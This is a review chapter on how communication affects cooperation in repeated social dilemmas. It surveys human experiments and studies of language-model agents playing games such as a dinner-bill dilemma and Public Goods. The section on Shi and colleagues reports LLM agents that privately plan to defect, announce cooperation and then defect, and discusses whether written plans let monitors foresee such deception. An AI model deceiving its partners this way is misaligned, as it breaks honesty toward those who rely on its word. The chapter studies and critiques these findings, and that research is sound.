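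Noise is the best reason to let players talk again during play. If one signal in ten is wrong, players will probably see an apparent violation of their initial agreement within a few rounds. Dvorak and Fehrler's participants kept cooperating under those conditions only if they could keep talking. The same probably applies to dilemmas such as Cleanup, where players often cannot see whether a partner is working, although none of these experiments tested such a dilemma.

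Further conversation helps with a partner that lapses but means to return to cooperation, as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always did after apologising. It does not help with a partner whose messages bear little relation to its next move, and it may do harm if the listener keeps giving that partner another chance. Mistral Large 3 was such a partner, and its past moves would have been a better guide to its next move than its apologies.

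Researchers who don't know which case they face can start with a single chat and record when cooperation first breaks down, whether a real defection or a false signal caused it, and how many rounds of cooperation the pair then lose. Later talk has little to add if cooperation breaks down in only a few games, but if it breaks down in many, it is worth letting pairs talk again, perhaps only after an apparent defection. That restriction would show whether talk repairs cooperation without giving every pair more time to chat.

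## Fixed protocols: announce an action, then act

In a promise protocol, each agent announces an action from a list, then takes an action from the same list. The researcher compares the two to see whether the agent kept its promise. This requires much less interpretation than free conversation, where players choose what to promise and how to word it. However, players cannot say "I'll cooperate if you do", or explain a lapse, unless the designer has provided for it. In the simplest protocols, nothing enforces the announcement, so it remains cheap talk.

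### What the designer decides

Players may be able to promise one of two actions, a number from a range, or a whole rule for play. With two actions, a player either keeps its word or breaks it, but numerical promises can be broken to different degrees. A fisherman who announces a catch of 2 and takes 3 breaks his word less badly than one who takes 5. If the researcher counts every mismatch as a break, having more options produces higher break rates. An agent that picked both its announcement and its action at random would break half its promises with two options and five in six with six options. The direction of the mismatch also matters, because a player who gives more than it promised has technically broken a promise too.

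Players can announce simultaneously or in turn. Only taking turns lets them adapt to what others say, and even then the first speaker cannot. Suppose only one of five players needs to do an unpleasant job. The first speaker offers, three others then offer too, and the first speaker drops out. This counts as a broken announcement, although the player only responded to new information. Letting players revise their announcements in a second pass would separate cases like this from attempts to mislead.

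Promising can be optional or compulsory. If it is optional, a player can defect without lying by staying silent, though its silence may make others wary. Compulsory announcements force a player that plans to defect to either lie or admit it. Rates of broken promises are hard to compare between the two designs, because the optional design leaves out players who chose not to promise.

Finally, the designer must decide who sees the record. In most repeated experiments, all players see every announcement and action after each round. The designer can also show them whether a partner kept its promises in an earlier game with other players.

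### A ready-made promise

A fixed wording can weaken a promise. Charness and Dufwenberg (2010), in *Bare promises*, studied this in a form of trust game, where one player decides whether to rely on another who can then take advantage. In their earlier work, the second player could write a free-form message, but here that player could send only a ready-made promise or nothing. In an earlier version of the paper, *Broken Promises*, they report that the ready-made promise helped much less than free-form messages, and that people behaved much as they did without messages.

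If people kept promises only because they disliked making a false statement, a ready-made promise should work about as well as one they wrote themselves. Charness and Dufwenberg found only limited support for that idea, and equally limited support for guilt aversion, the theory that people keep promises to avoid letting down someone who expects them to keep their word.

Ready-made messages sometimes work well, as the paper slips did in Charness's stag hunts. But senders there had an incentive to keep their word, whereas a sender in the trust game has to give up money to keep the promise. The contrast suggests that a bare announcement is enough to coordinate people whose interests mostly agree, and that a personal message helps more when keeping the promise means giving up money. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible reading.

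### Pledging how much to take

*(Un)Trustworthy Pledges and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Goeschl and Soldà, 2023) used a numerical protocol in a repeated game. They based the design on the Paris climate agreement, under which countries publish intended emission cuts that nobody can enforce. Three people shared a pool of 60 tokens, and each could take up to 20. A token paid 10 cents to the person who took it, or 5 cents to each of the three if it stayed in the pool. Taking a token therefore gained the taker 5 cents and cost the other two 5 cents each. If nobody took any, each person earned 300 cents, and if everyone took 20, each earned 200.

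In each of five rounds, all three had to pledge at the same time how many tokens they would take. They then saw the pledges, took their tokens and learned what everyone had done.

One member of each group had already played a game against other people, in which they could promise to choose a cooperative option or say nothing. The cooperative option earned them 50 cents, and the selfish option earned them 100. About 86 per cent of these players made the promise, and 27 per cent of those broke it. Goeschl and Soldà showed the record of that game to the other two group members in some groups and hid it in others. The table gives the average number of tokens those two members took per round.

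| Third player's earlier promise | Record hidden | Record visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | 14.2 | 11.8 |
| **Broken** | 15.7 | 16.5 |

Goeschl and Soldà conclude that a visible good record encourages cooperation, while a bad one does not reduce it. The good record reduced takings by 2.4 tokens, a barely significant difference (p = 0.047).

There are reasons to doubt even this result. When the record was hidden, people in the first round took 2.6 fewer tokens if their partner had kept the earlier promise. They could not have known about the promise, and differences in the partners' pledges explain only about 0.4 tokens of this difference. Chance can apparently produce gaps as large as the reported effect. The groups in the two conditions also differed from the start. Although everyone had received the same instructions, 81 per cent of promises had been kept in the visible condition and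 only 62 per cent in the hidden one.

The claim that a bad record does no harm is even weaker. Only 26 groups saw a broken promise. Goeschl and Soldà's regression estimates the effect as 0.9 extra tokens with a standard error of 1.5, so an increase of 3 tokens would also be consistent with the data.

The pledges did influence how much people took. In the first round, for each extra token the third player pledged to take, the other two took about 0.2 more on average. When the third player's record was visible, the estimate was 0.4 if that player had broken the earlier promise and 0.2 if they had kept it. Goeschl and Soldà interpret this as showing that people respond more cooperatively to the same pledge when it comes from someone trustworthy. However, their regression has no separate term for the record, so the lower estimate for promise-keepers could mean either that people responded less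 to each extra token pledged or that they took less whatever the pledge.

Over the whole game, people who had kept the earlier promise took an average of 1.7 tokens more than they pledged, and people who had broken it took 3.1 more, but the difference was not significant. In the last two rounds, the averages were 1.9 and 4.1, and the difference was significant. With a short game, researchers could therefore fail to distinguish someone who means to honour a pledge from someone who is building up trust to exploit later.

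This experiment had no group without a pledge stage, so it cannot show whether pledging helped overall. Takings rose over the five rounds in all four conditions. In the 2024 journal version, Goeschl and Soldà call the earlier evidence on pledges inconclusive. They cite a 1994 experiment by Chen and Komorita in which non-binding pledges did not raise contributions, and a 2021 experiment by Koessler and colleagues in which a non-binding pledge worked as well as a binding one.

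### Agents that plan, announce and act

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, added a private step before the announcement. They put groups of five language-model agents through ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent went through three stages:

1. It wrote a private plan, giving its intended action, what it would say and how it would react to the others.
2. It announced an action to the group with a short message, in a fixed order, after reading the earlier announcements.
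3. It read all the announcements and chose its action.

The agents then saw what everyone had announced, done and earned. Each gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 and a short assessment, and read these notes when planning the next round. The models wrote their own announcements, whereas the researchers had assigned them in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a one-round study by the same group.

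The models were GPT-5.2 (December 2025), Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The study did not cover the newer models their makers have since released. Shi and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own payoff. Their published prompts do not mention the number of rounds or whether another would follow. An agent could guess from the notes on earlier rounds that there would be more, but it had no stated discount factor.

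The plan allows a finer classification of broken promises. If an agent planned to defect, announced cooperation and then defected, Shi and colleagues call the break premeditated. If it planned and announced cooperation but then defected, they call it impulsive. The premeditation rate is

broken announcements that already differed from the plan ÷ all broken announcements.

In games with two actions, an agent whose announcement differed from both its plan and its final action must have done what it planned. In games where agents choose numbers, the plan, announcement and action can all differ. Shi and colleagues say they exclude such cases, but their formula would include them, so the premeditation rates for number games may be slightly too high.

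They used six games. In one, five diners split a restaurant bill. The others were:

- **El Farol Bar:** going to the bar pays 10 if at most two of the five go and −5 if more do. Staying home pays 0.
- **Tragedy of the Commons:** each agent catches up to five fish and keeps them, but if the total exceeds 15, everyone gets nothing.
- **Volunteer's Dilemma:** a volunteer gets 0 and the others get 1. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets −5.
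- **Public Goods:** each agent has five tokens and can put any number into a pool, which grows by half before all five share it equally.
- **Weakest Link:** each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own.

The next table gives the break rate when all five agents were copies of the same model, with the premeditation rate in brackets, calculated from Shi and colleagues' breakdown. Each cell covers 1,000 announcements.

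| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dinner bill** | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| **El Farol Bar** | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| **Tragedy of the Commons** | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| **Public Goods** | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
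| **Weakest Link** | 15.3% (76%) | 0.0% (none broken) | 25.0% (75%) |

Models break their announcements at rates from 0 to 98.6 per cent, though no single model covers that whole range. A model's rate in one game is a poor guide to its rate in another. Llama, for example, kept nine in ten of its announcements in the fishing game and almost none in the bar game.

Most broken promises were premeditated, except in four pairings of model and game: GPT-5.2 in the bar game and the Volunteer's Dilemma, Claude in the Volunteer's Dilemma, and Llama in the Tragedy of the Commons. In the bar and volunteer games, an agent's best action depends on how many others choose it. The agents announced in turn, so some may have had good reason to change course after hearing the rest. Shi and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-5.2 learned to leave the volunteering to others. The rates they report are not enough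 to tell which explanation is right.

Agents have the least reason to mislead each other in Weakest Link. An agent that puts in an effort of 1 earns 1 whether the others put in 1 or 5, so it gains nothing by making them work harder. Claude's agents announced full effort, delivered it and earned the maximum of 5.00 in every round. GPT-5.2 also kept most of its announcements but earned only 0.62 on average, and no GPT-5.2 agent ever earned more than 3. To earn more, the agents had to agree on a high effort as well as keep their announcements.

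### The dinner bill worked through

An expensive dish gives a diner 10 in enjoyment and adds 8 to the bill. A cheap dish gives 5 and adds 2. If k of the five diners order the expensive dish, the bill is 10 + 6k, and each pays 2 + 1.2k. A diner who orders the cheap dish nets 3 − 1.2k, and one who orders the expensive dish nets 8 − 1.2k.

| Number ordering expensive | Each cheap diner earns | Each expensive diner earns |
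|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3.00 | – |
| **1** | 1.80 | 6.80 |
| **4** | −1.80 | 3.20 |
| **5** | – | 2.00 |

Switching from the cheap meal to the expensive one gains a diner 5 in enjoyment and adds 1.20 to its share of the bill, a net gain of 3.80 whatever the others order. It also costs each of the other four diners 1.20, so the game is a five-player prisoner's dilemma. Under grim trigger, a defector would gain 3.80 once and lose 1.00 in every later round, so cooperation can last only if the discount factor δ satisfies δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3.8, or δ of at least about 0.79.

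The three models behaved in quite different ways:

| | Announced | Ordered | Break rate | Average payoff | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | Cheap | Expensive | 96.7% | 2.00 | 1.2 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | Expensive | Cheap | 98.4% | 2.99 | 1.1 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Cheap at first, then mostly expensive | Expensive | 26.7% | 2.00 | 2.6 |

GPT-5.2's agents promised to cooperate and then defected. Llama's agents announced that they would defect and then cooperated, so they broke nearly every announcement but still earned almost the highest payoff that all five diners can get at once. Claude's agents were the most truthful, but mostly because they announced that they would defect and did. Ranking the models by break rate would therefore put Llama's agents last, although they were the only cooperative group.

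It is not clear why Llama did this. It behaved similarly at the bar, where its agents announced that they would go and then stayed home, earning almost exactly 0. That announcement might have discouraged others from going, but announcing an expensive order in the dinner game has no obvious benefit for the speaker. Llama may have confused what it was supposed to say with what it was supposed to do, much as Mistral Large 3 may have confused its option labels after apologising. In their notes, Llama's agents gave each other the lowest trust scores in the table, even though they ordered the cheap meal nearly every time. This may be because the scale ran from "will definitely defect/lie" to "reliably follows through" and had no score for an agent that cooperates after saying it won't.

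### Four patterns over ten rounds

In 10 of the 18 single-model groups, agents broke at least 86 per cent of their announcements in the first round, before they had any experience of one another. A one-round study would have recorded only this behaviour, but Shi and colleagues distinguish four patterns in the following nine rounds.

Some groups kept breaking nearly all their promises. The share of promises broken stayed between 90 and 100 per cent for GPT-5.2 in the dinner game and Llama in the bar game, and between 83 and 91 per cent for Llama in Public Goods.

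Other models became truthful quickly. In the dinner game, Claude's rate of untruthful announcements fell from 100 to 6 per cent after one round, then mostly stayed between 12 and 28 per cent. In Public Goods, its rate fell from 100 to 17 per cent after one round and to 8 per cent by the last, while GPT-5.2's took a few rounds longer to fall from 97 to around 5 per cent.

The decline was slower in a third set. Llama's rate fell from 72 to 10 per cent in Weakest Link and GPT-5.2's from 57 to 11 per cent, while Claude's fell from 95 to 41 per cent in the Tragedy of the Commons.

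GPT-5.2's rate in the Volunteer's Dilemma rose from 10 per cent to a peak of 38 per cent, which Shi and colleagues call the only increase. Llama's rate in the same game dropped from 98 to 41 per cent after the first round, then climbed back to about 70, so it does not fit any of the four patterns well.

The two models' break rates followed similar paths, but GPT-5.2's agents gave up on cooperation while Claude's slowly built some. The payoffs show this difference, because the average payoff in Public Goods is 5 plus half the average contribution. GPT-5.2's payoffs in the last four rounds were between 5.00 and 5.03, so its agents had learned to announce honestly that they would contribute almost nothing. Claude's agents contributed nothing in the first two rounds, but their average payoff then rose to 6.07, which implies an average contribution of about 2.1 tokens out of 5. Shi and colleagues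 caution that the move towards honesty could reflect sensitivity to the prompt rather than strategic learning.

### Groups that mix models

Shi and colleagues also placed one agent among four copies of another model and had the single agent announce either first or last. The payoffs in the dinner game were as follows.

| Group | Single agent earned, others earned (single agent announces first) | Single agent earned, others earned (single agent announces last) |
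|---|---|---|
| **One Llama, four GPT-5.2** | 0.82, 2.37 | 0.23, 2.68 |
| **One Llama, four Claude** | 0.02, 2.62 | −0.10, 2.67 |
| **One GPT-5.2, four Llama** | 4.15, 2.60 | 6.31, 1.82 |
| **One Claude, four Llama** | 5.99, 1.95 | 5.54, 1.98 |

Llama did worse than its partners in every group, and Shi and colleagues found that the gaps appeared in the first round and did not close. By contrast, when GPT-5.2 and Claude were grouped together, everyone ordered the expensive option and earned 2.00.

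They attribute the gaps to differences in how the models understand announcements. On their account, Llama treats an announcement as binding, so it places a cheap order when the others announce cheap orders, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk and place expensive orders regardless.

Shi and colleagues' own figures fit this account poorly. All diners split the bill equally, so their payoffs differ only because of what each one ordered, and an expensive order is worth 5 more than a cheap one. Llama earned 2.60 less than the four Claude agents, so it ordered expensive 52 percentage points less often. The payoff levels imply that the Claude agents ordered expensive practically every time and Llama about 48 per cent of the time. Yet Shi and colleagues classed only 14 per cent of the Claude agents' announcements as deceptive. So most of the time the Claude agents said they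 would order expensive and did, and Llama still ordered cheap about half the time.

GPT-5.2's agents deceived far more often, in 79 per cent of cases, but gained less from Llama. The same arithmetic implies that Llama ordered cheap only about 31 per cent of the time in that group. If Llama lost because it believed false announcements, it should have lost more to GPT-5.2, which made more of them.

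The study's measure of compliance does not support the explanation. Llama's order matched a Claude agent's announcement in 55 per cent of cases, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Claude's orders matched Llama's announcements in 80 per cent of cases, but mainly because Llama usually announced an expensive order, which Claude was going to choose anyway. A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order cheaply, as it did with copies of itself even when everyone had announced expensive orders. Running the same mixed groups without announcements would show how much of the gap depends on the announcements.

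In one contrary result, two Llama agents grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 more than their partners. Shi and colleagues do not explain the reversal, and until someone does, it is hard to say that Llama generally loses to GPT-5.2.

A payoff gap does not always indicate exploitation either. Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in the El Farol Bar game as minimal, but their detailed results include the largest gap in the study. A single Claude agent announcing last among four Llama agents earned 8.55, while the Llamas earned 0.04. The Llamas nearly always stayed home, which gives a payoff of 0 whatever Claude does, and Claude took a place they had left empty.

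Despite these doubts, it makes sense for designers to test the combination of models they intend to use. A group of agents that cooperates when all its members run on one model may do badly when a different model joins, and single-model results do not reliably predict how the mixed group will behave. Designers can also state in the instructions what an announcement means, a remedy that Shi and colleagues suggest testing.

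### What a written plan can show

The premeditation rate depends on plans that the models wrote, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these plans may not reflect what a model computed. A model could choose its action without mentioning it in the plan, or write a plausible plan that did not affect the choice.

The protocol creates a further difficulty because the agents reread their own plans before announcing and before acting. An agent that has written "announce cheap, order expensive" may follow that text simply because it is there, and the plan could then be a cause of the broken promise as well as a record of it. The planning prompt also had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Planning first might also weaken the effect of the announcements, as choosing an action first did in Charness's stag hunts.

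None of this affects the break rates or payoffs, which depend only on announcements and actions. A high premeditation rate means that anyone monitoring such agents could usually have foreseen the break by reading the plan, but the agents might have broken fewer promises if nobody had asked them to plan. To find out, researchers could omit the planning stage in half of the groups, and in others collect the plan but withhold it from the agent when it announces and acts.

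## Restricted signals: stock phrases, numbers and learned symbols

A promise protocol limits players to naming an action. Other studies limit them to a menu of stock phrases, a string of numbers, or symbols that have no meaning until the agents learn to use them.

Researchers restrict signals mainly to gain control. When everyone chooses from the same menu, nobody has to decide afterwards what a message meant, and a program can send the same messages as a person without its wording revealing that it is a program. Sometimes restricted signals are the only option, because an agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning has no language. Restriction also helps to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message at all. For example, a researcher can send random digits through a channel for numbers and see whether behaviour still changes.

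### Phrases tied to a strategy

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) presents S# ("S sharp"), a learning algorithm that plays repeated games and talks in stock phrases. It first computes a set of strategies, called experts, from the description of the game. Some experts offer a deal, such as mutual cooperation or taking turns, and punish a partner that breaks it. Others make the same offers but never punish, and one is a simple reinforcement learner.

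S# chooses among the experts with the help of an aspiration level α, the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It considers only experts that could earn at least α, follows one of them for m rounds, and then updates α from the average payoff R over those rounds:

new α = λᵐ × old α + (1 − λᵐ) × R,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly α moves. Take a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 to a lone defector and 0 to its partner. Suppose λ is 0.9, m is 2 and α starts at 4. An expert that offers mutual cooperation can earn only 3, so S# ignores it at first. After two rounds of mutual defection α falls to 0.81 × 4 + 0.19 × 1 = 3.43, and after two more it falls to 2.97. Mutual cooperation now meets the aspiration, and S# will consider it.

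The experts that punish do so until the partner has earned less than it would have by cooperating. In the same game, a partner that defects once earns 5 instead of 3, then at most 1 per round under punishment. After one round of punishment it has 6 points, the same as if it had cooperated throughout. After two rounds it has 7 instead of 9, so the punishment ends.

Crandall and colleagues attached phrases to these steps. An expert that punishes begins by stating what it expects both players to do and threatening to punish any deviation. It then sends praise if the partner complies and a complaint if the partner does not. If the partner has gained by defecting, the expert announces a punishment, sends gloating messages while carrying it out, and then sends a message of forgiveness and repeats the offer. The phrases match what the algorithm plans to do, and they work in any game because they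 refer to fairness, expectations and punishment, not particular moves.

S# also responds to its partner's proposals. If a proposal could meet its aspiration, S# chooses only among experts whose offers match that proposal. A partner could exploit this by repeatedly proposing cooperation and then defecting, so S# relies less on proposals from partners that do not follow them. It also stops sending messages when a partner repeatedly ignores its offers.

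In the last of three user studies, 66 volunteers played three repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma, on a screen that hid whether their partner was a person or S#. In some conditions, both players could send phrases from the menu before each round, and each saw the other's phrases only after sending its own. The menu had 19 phrases, according to the 2017 preprint of *Cooperating with Machines*. Talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated about as often in silence as people did with talk. When the copies could talk, they cooperated far more consistently.

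S# sent more threats and hostile remarks than people did, and less praise. Even so, Crandall and colleagues detected no difference in how people rated S# and human partners for intelligence or clarity, or in how often they thought each was human.

### Was the sincerity built in?

S# usually did what it said because its designers built it to choose phrases based on what it was about to do. Many human players broke some of their commitments, and Crandall and colleagues cite a 2017 study of noisy repeated games by Arechar and colleagues as showing the same. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if everyone had kept their word and kept cooperating once cooperation was established. That estimate holds all other behaviour fixed, but players with more reliable partners would probably have behaved differently in other ways.

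Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, object that S#'s signalling is heavily engineered, since the designers chose the phrases and hard-coded their link to behaviour. The objection is fair if the question is whether a learning agent would discover honest signalling for itself, because S# learned which strategy to follow but could not say one thing and plan another.

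The objection applies less to the result for pairs of people. They could lie with the same menu, yet talk still doubled their cooperation. Stock phrases can therefore help even when sincerity isn't enforced by design. In Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, by contrast, a bare promise had much less effect than free-form messages. Crandall's players met the same partner for many rounds, so they had something to lose by breaking their word, and their menu offered much more than a single promise.

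When S# was allowed to talk, it began both to speak and to listen. In a game about sharing blocks, an early version that spoke but ignored replies still earned substantially more when playing with people than the silent algorithm did, so speaking alone seems to account for part of the benefit.

### A robot with a script

The same block game allows a rough comparison between unscripted and scripted communication. Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, had two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each had three. A set that matched in colour or shape, or had nothing in common, paid the sum of the values printed on its blocks. Any other set lost a quarter of that sum. In the best fair arrangement, one player took the valuable squares and the other the triangles, and they swapped between rounds. A safer arrangement was for both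 to collect middling sets every round.

Twenty pairs of people played 15 rounds without knowing in advance how many rounds there would be. Those who could talk freely earned an average of $1.08 each per round, compared with $0.67 for those who could not. Silent pairs never alternated the squares and triangles, but they usually settled on the safer arrangement.

In a later study, 45 people played against a robot controlled by S#. They could always speak to it in stock phrases, but Whiting and colleagues varied the robot's signals. When it gave none, the players cooperated in about 25 per cent of rounds. The rate more than doubled when the robot stated its proposals and expectations, and also when it only showed facial expressions and talked about its feelings. The expressions matched the algorithm's internal state, so people could also learn from them how satisfied it was with their play.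 The second result therefore doesn't show that any friendly signal would work.

Of the 28 people who discussed alternating with a robot that gave either kind of signal, 23 eventually achieved it, but only three of the eight who proposed it to the silent robot did. Of the five who did not, one tried to alternate while the robot was trying to bully him or her, and two refused to give up the squares when the robot's turn came.

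The robot's phrases were sincere, but its proposals were not always fair. It proposed keeping the squares for itself permanently in 12 of the 22 interactions in which it could state its strategy, while people made the equivalent demand in four. Stating its strategy still helped both sides. People earned $0.76 per round when the robot stated its strategy and $0.46 when it did not, while the robot earned $1.04 and $0.76 respectively. When the robot stated its strategy, it and its partner averaged $0.90 each, compared with $1.08 for two people in free conversation. The script may explain some of that gap, as may the robot's excessive demands.

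Whiting and colleagues tested whether people simply disliked playing a machine by having a human confederate secretly follow S#'s instructions in silence. The results were much like those for the silent robot, and both players lost money in far more rounds than when two ordinary people played. The algorithm's strategy therefore seems to have been the main problem. Two silent people would both settle for the safe arrangement, but S# kept playing for a better outcome, and without words people could not tell what its moves were meant to achieve.

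### Strings of numbers

Restricting language models to numbers removes most of what they would normally write. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) tested this restriction on GPT-4o (November 2024), DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) and Mistral Large (December 2025). The study did not cover newer models from OpenAI and DeepSeek.

As in the group's 2025 study, two copies of the same model played each game, and the researchers told each copy to be cooperative or selfish. Neither knew the other's instructions. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and two others. In Snowdrift, each player would rather let the other clear a blocked road, but both do worst if neither clears it. In Harmony, cooperating pays more whatever the other does. Before choosing, the agents saw one of the following:

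- messages they had written to each other in English;
- strings of ten numbers, decimal or hexadecimal, that they had sent as messages;
- strings of ten numbers that they had produced when asked for a random sequence;
- random numbers that the researchers' software had inserted;
- nothing.

Inserting numbers tests whether the mere presence of a message matters. When the agents were asked to produce sequences, they chose the numbers themselves but were not told to communicate.

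An earlier version, from January 2026, reports results only for GPT-4o. The researchers also tried Claude and Mistral models but excluded them because their play was unstable and departed from theory, so the January results describe a model chosen for behaving as theory predicts. That version also gives Snowdrift payoffs that, read as rewards, make it a prisoner's dilemma, with 5 for a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. The October version corrects this by giving a lone cooperator 1 and mutual defectors 0, so only its results apply to Snowdrift.

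The table shows how often agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma in five of the comparisons that the October version highlights. The ten-round figures cover only the last round.

| Model and pair | Rounds | With English messages | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, both selfish** | 1 | 14% | 0% in silence |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5, both selfish** | 1 | 2% | 53% with decimal messages |
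| **DeepSeek-V3, both selfish** | 1 | 33% | 74% in all other conditions |
| **GPT-4o, one of each** | 10 | 53% | 19% with numbers of any kind |
| **DeepSeek-V3, both selfish** | 10 | 18% | 96% with numbers of any kind |

GPT-4o cooperated more when agents exchanged messages in English, but DeepSeek-V3 defected more. Even when told to be selfish, DeepSeek-V3 mostly cooperated unless it wrote and read messages in words. Writing as a selfish character may have led it to act selfishly. The instructions also told agents to "be convincing" in English messages but not in numeric ones, so the two conditions differ in more than message format. Having agents write messages that nobody receives would show whether writing or reading them changes the agents' choices.

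A message can succeed and still lower cooperation, because a cooperative agent that learns its partner is selfish does well to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and to hunt rabbits in the stag hunt. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, decimal messages reduced cooperation in mixed GPT-4o pairs from 49 to 34 per cent. If the selfish agents always defected, as they did without messages, the cooperative agents' cooperation rate fell from 98 to 68 per cent. In the stag hunt, English and decimal messages reduced cooperation from 52 to 35 per cent.

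Random numbers also changed behaviour. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, pairs of cooperative Mistral agents cooperated 59 per cent of the time after seeing inserted random numbers, and 95 per cent of the time in the comparison conditions. In the ten-round games, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to cooperate more after inserted random numbers than after messages with some meaning, especially if one of the agents was selfish. The presence of random numbers clearly affected Mistral's choices, although Buscemi and colleagues say that noise leaves decisions untouched. Their evidence is that choices did not depend on which random numbers an agent saw. Researchers who compare messages only with silence could mistake this kind of disturbance for communication.

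The ten-round results are weak evidence about repeated dilemmas. The prompt gave agents the number of rounds and specified that only the final round's penalty would count. Defecting in any of the first nine rounds therefore carried no penalty, and agents could not punish a defection in the tenth because no round followed it. In effect, the agents played a single round after nine rounds of unpenalized moves, which were a kind of cheap talk. Buscemi and colleagues observe that repetition often reduced cooperation, but this is not evidence against the argument that future losses can sustain cooperation.

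There is also no good evidence that numbers can substitute for language. With GPT-4o, cooperation followed a similar pattern over the ten rounds under decimal and English messages, with an average correlation of 0.50. But the correlation between games with no messages and games with English messages was 0.49, so the similarity probably came from the games themselves.

### Symbols that agents learn

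Cao and colleagues tested whether trained agents would develop meanings for symbols that initially had none. Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each knew how much it valued each item but not how much the other did. They took turns proposing a division, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. Each game had a random limit of four to ten turns, and if the agents reached it without agreeing, neither got anything.

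In some versions, the agents saw each other's proposals, which were binding because accepting one put it into effect. In others, they could send strings of arbitrary symbols, which committed them to nothing. When only the symbols were available, each agent still chose a division at every turn, but the other could not see it and had to decide whether to accept it based on the symbols alone.

One exchange between two self-interested agents, A and B, shows how visible proposals worked. The pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. A valued each pepper at 8 points, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1, while B valued them at 8, 3 and 2. B first asked for four peppers and two cherries. A countered by asking for three peppers and four cherries. B then lowered its demand to four peppers and one cherry, and the exchange ended. B earned 35 points, and A, which got the rest, earned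 37. B lost 3 points by giving up the second cherry, and A gained 7. Together they earned 72 points, compared with the 77 they would have earned if each item had gone to the agent that valued it more.

Cao and colleagues also trained prosocial agents, whose reward was the sum of both agents' points. The table gives the average share of the best possible joint reward that pairs achieved, except in the marked cell.

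| What agents could see | Self-interested pairs | Prosocial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | 77% | 95% |
| **Symbols only** | 75% | 99% |
| **Proposals only** | 81–95% (middle half of games) | 93% |
| **Both** | 87% | 92% |

Self-interested agents used proposals to reach fairly even divisions, but symbols did not help them. When they used symbols, they mostly repeated a single one and tried to take everything. The theory of cheap talk predicts this, because an agent gains at least as much when its partner accepts a greedy proposal as when it accepts a fair one.

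Among prosocial agents, the one that moved second learned to use the symbols to reveal what it valued, while the first mostly listened. Letting the agents see each other's proposals as well as exchange symbols lowered their score from 99 to 92 per cent. Cao and colleagues suspect that proposals, which had a meaning from the start, were so easy to use that the agents never learned to use the symbols.

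Proposals were binding and had a fixed meaning that both agents could read, while the symbols had neither property. The experiment therefore does not show that self-interested agents need binding agreements, since shared meaning might be enough. A promise protocol without enforcement, in which agents announced divisions in numbers but could secretly submit different ones, would separate the two explanations. If self-interested agents still bargained well, shared meaning would be enough; otherwise they would need enforcement.

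The agents also had no memory of earlier negotiations, so they could not later punish a partner that misled them. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeating the game would give self-interested agents more reason to use symbols honestly, because partners could punish a mismatch between symbols and proposals. They did not test this, so their results apply to single negotiations, even though training ran through 500,000 batches of 128 games.

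In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of ten, some self-interested and some prosocial. Symbols were useful only when the agent and half the community were prosocial and the agents could not tell one another apart. Even then, members of the community differed in how they used the symbols with the same partner. Learned symbols may therefore be of little use with a stranger, unlike a phrase that people already understand.

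### Conditions, reasons and threats

Cooperation in a repeated dilemma is worthwhile because of its effect on later rounds, which a message naming only the next move leaves out. With Anwar and Georgalos's payoffs, a player who fully believes "I will cooperate this round", but learns nothing about later rounds, still gains by defecting. If the player instead believes "I will cooperate for as long as you do", then at a discount factor of 0.8 it would lose far more in later rounds by defecting than it gains now. A player can sometimes infer this condition from past play, but not in the first round.

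Strings of numbers can fail to convey even the sender's next move. In the one-round stag hunt, when a cooperative GPT-4o agent played a selfish one, the most common exchange was a string of 4s from the cooperative agent and a string of 3s from the selfish one. An agent earns 4 if both hunt stag, and 3 if it hunts rabbits while the other hunts stag. After this exchange, the cooperative agent hunted stag in nine runs and rabbits in nine.

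Players can find it harder to work out what to agree on when they cannot give reasons. Before their first round, one of Whiting and colleagues' talking pairs disagreed about whether to alternate squares and triangles or red and blue blocks, and discussed it until they chose the more profitable option. Another pair settled on red and blue without calculating the payoffs and kept to it, so free conversation does not guarantee that players will compare the payoffs. A menu of stock phrases could have offered both arrangements, but only if its designer had thought of them. Players who cannot give reasons also cannot explain that a signal of defection was false, as Dvorak and Fehrler's participants could.

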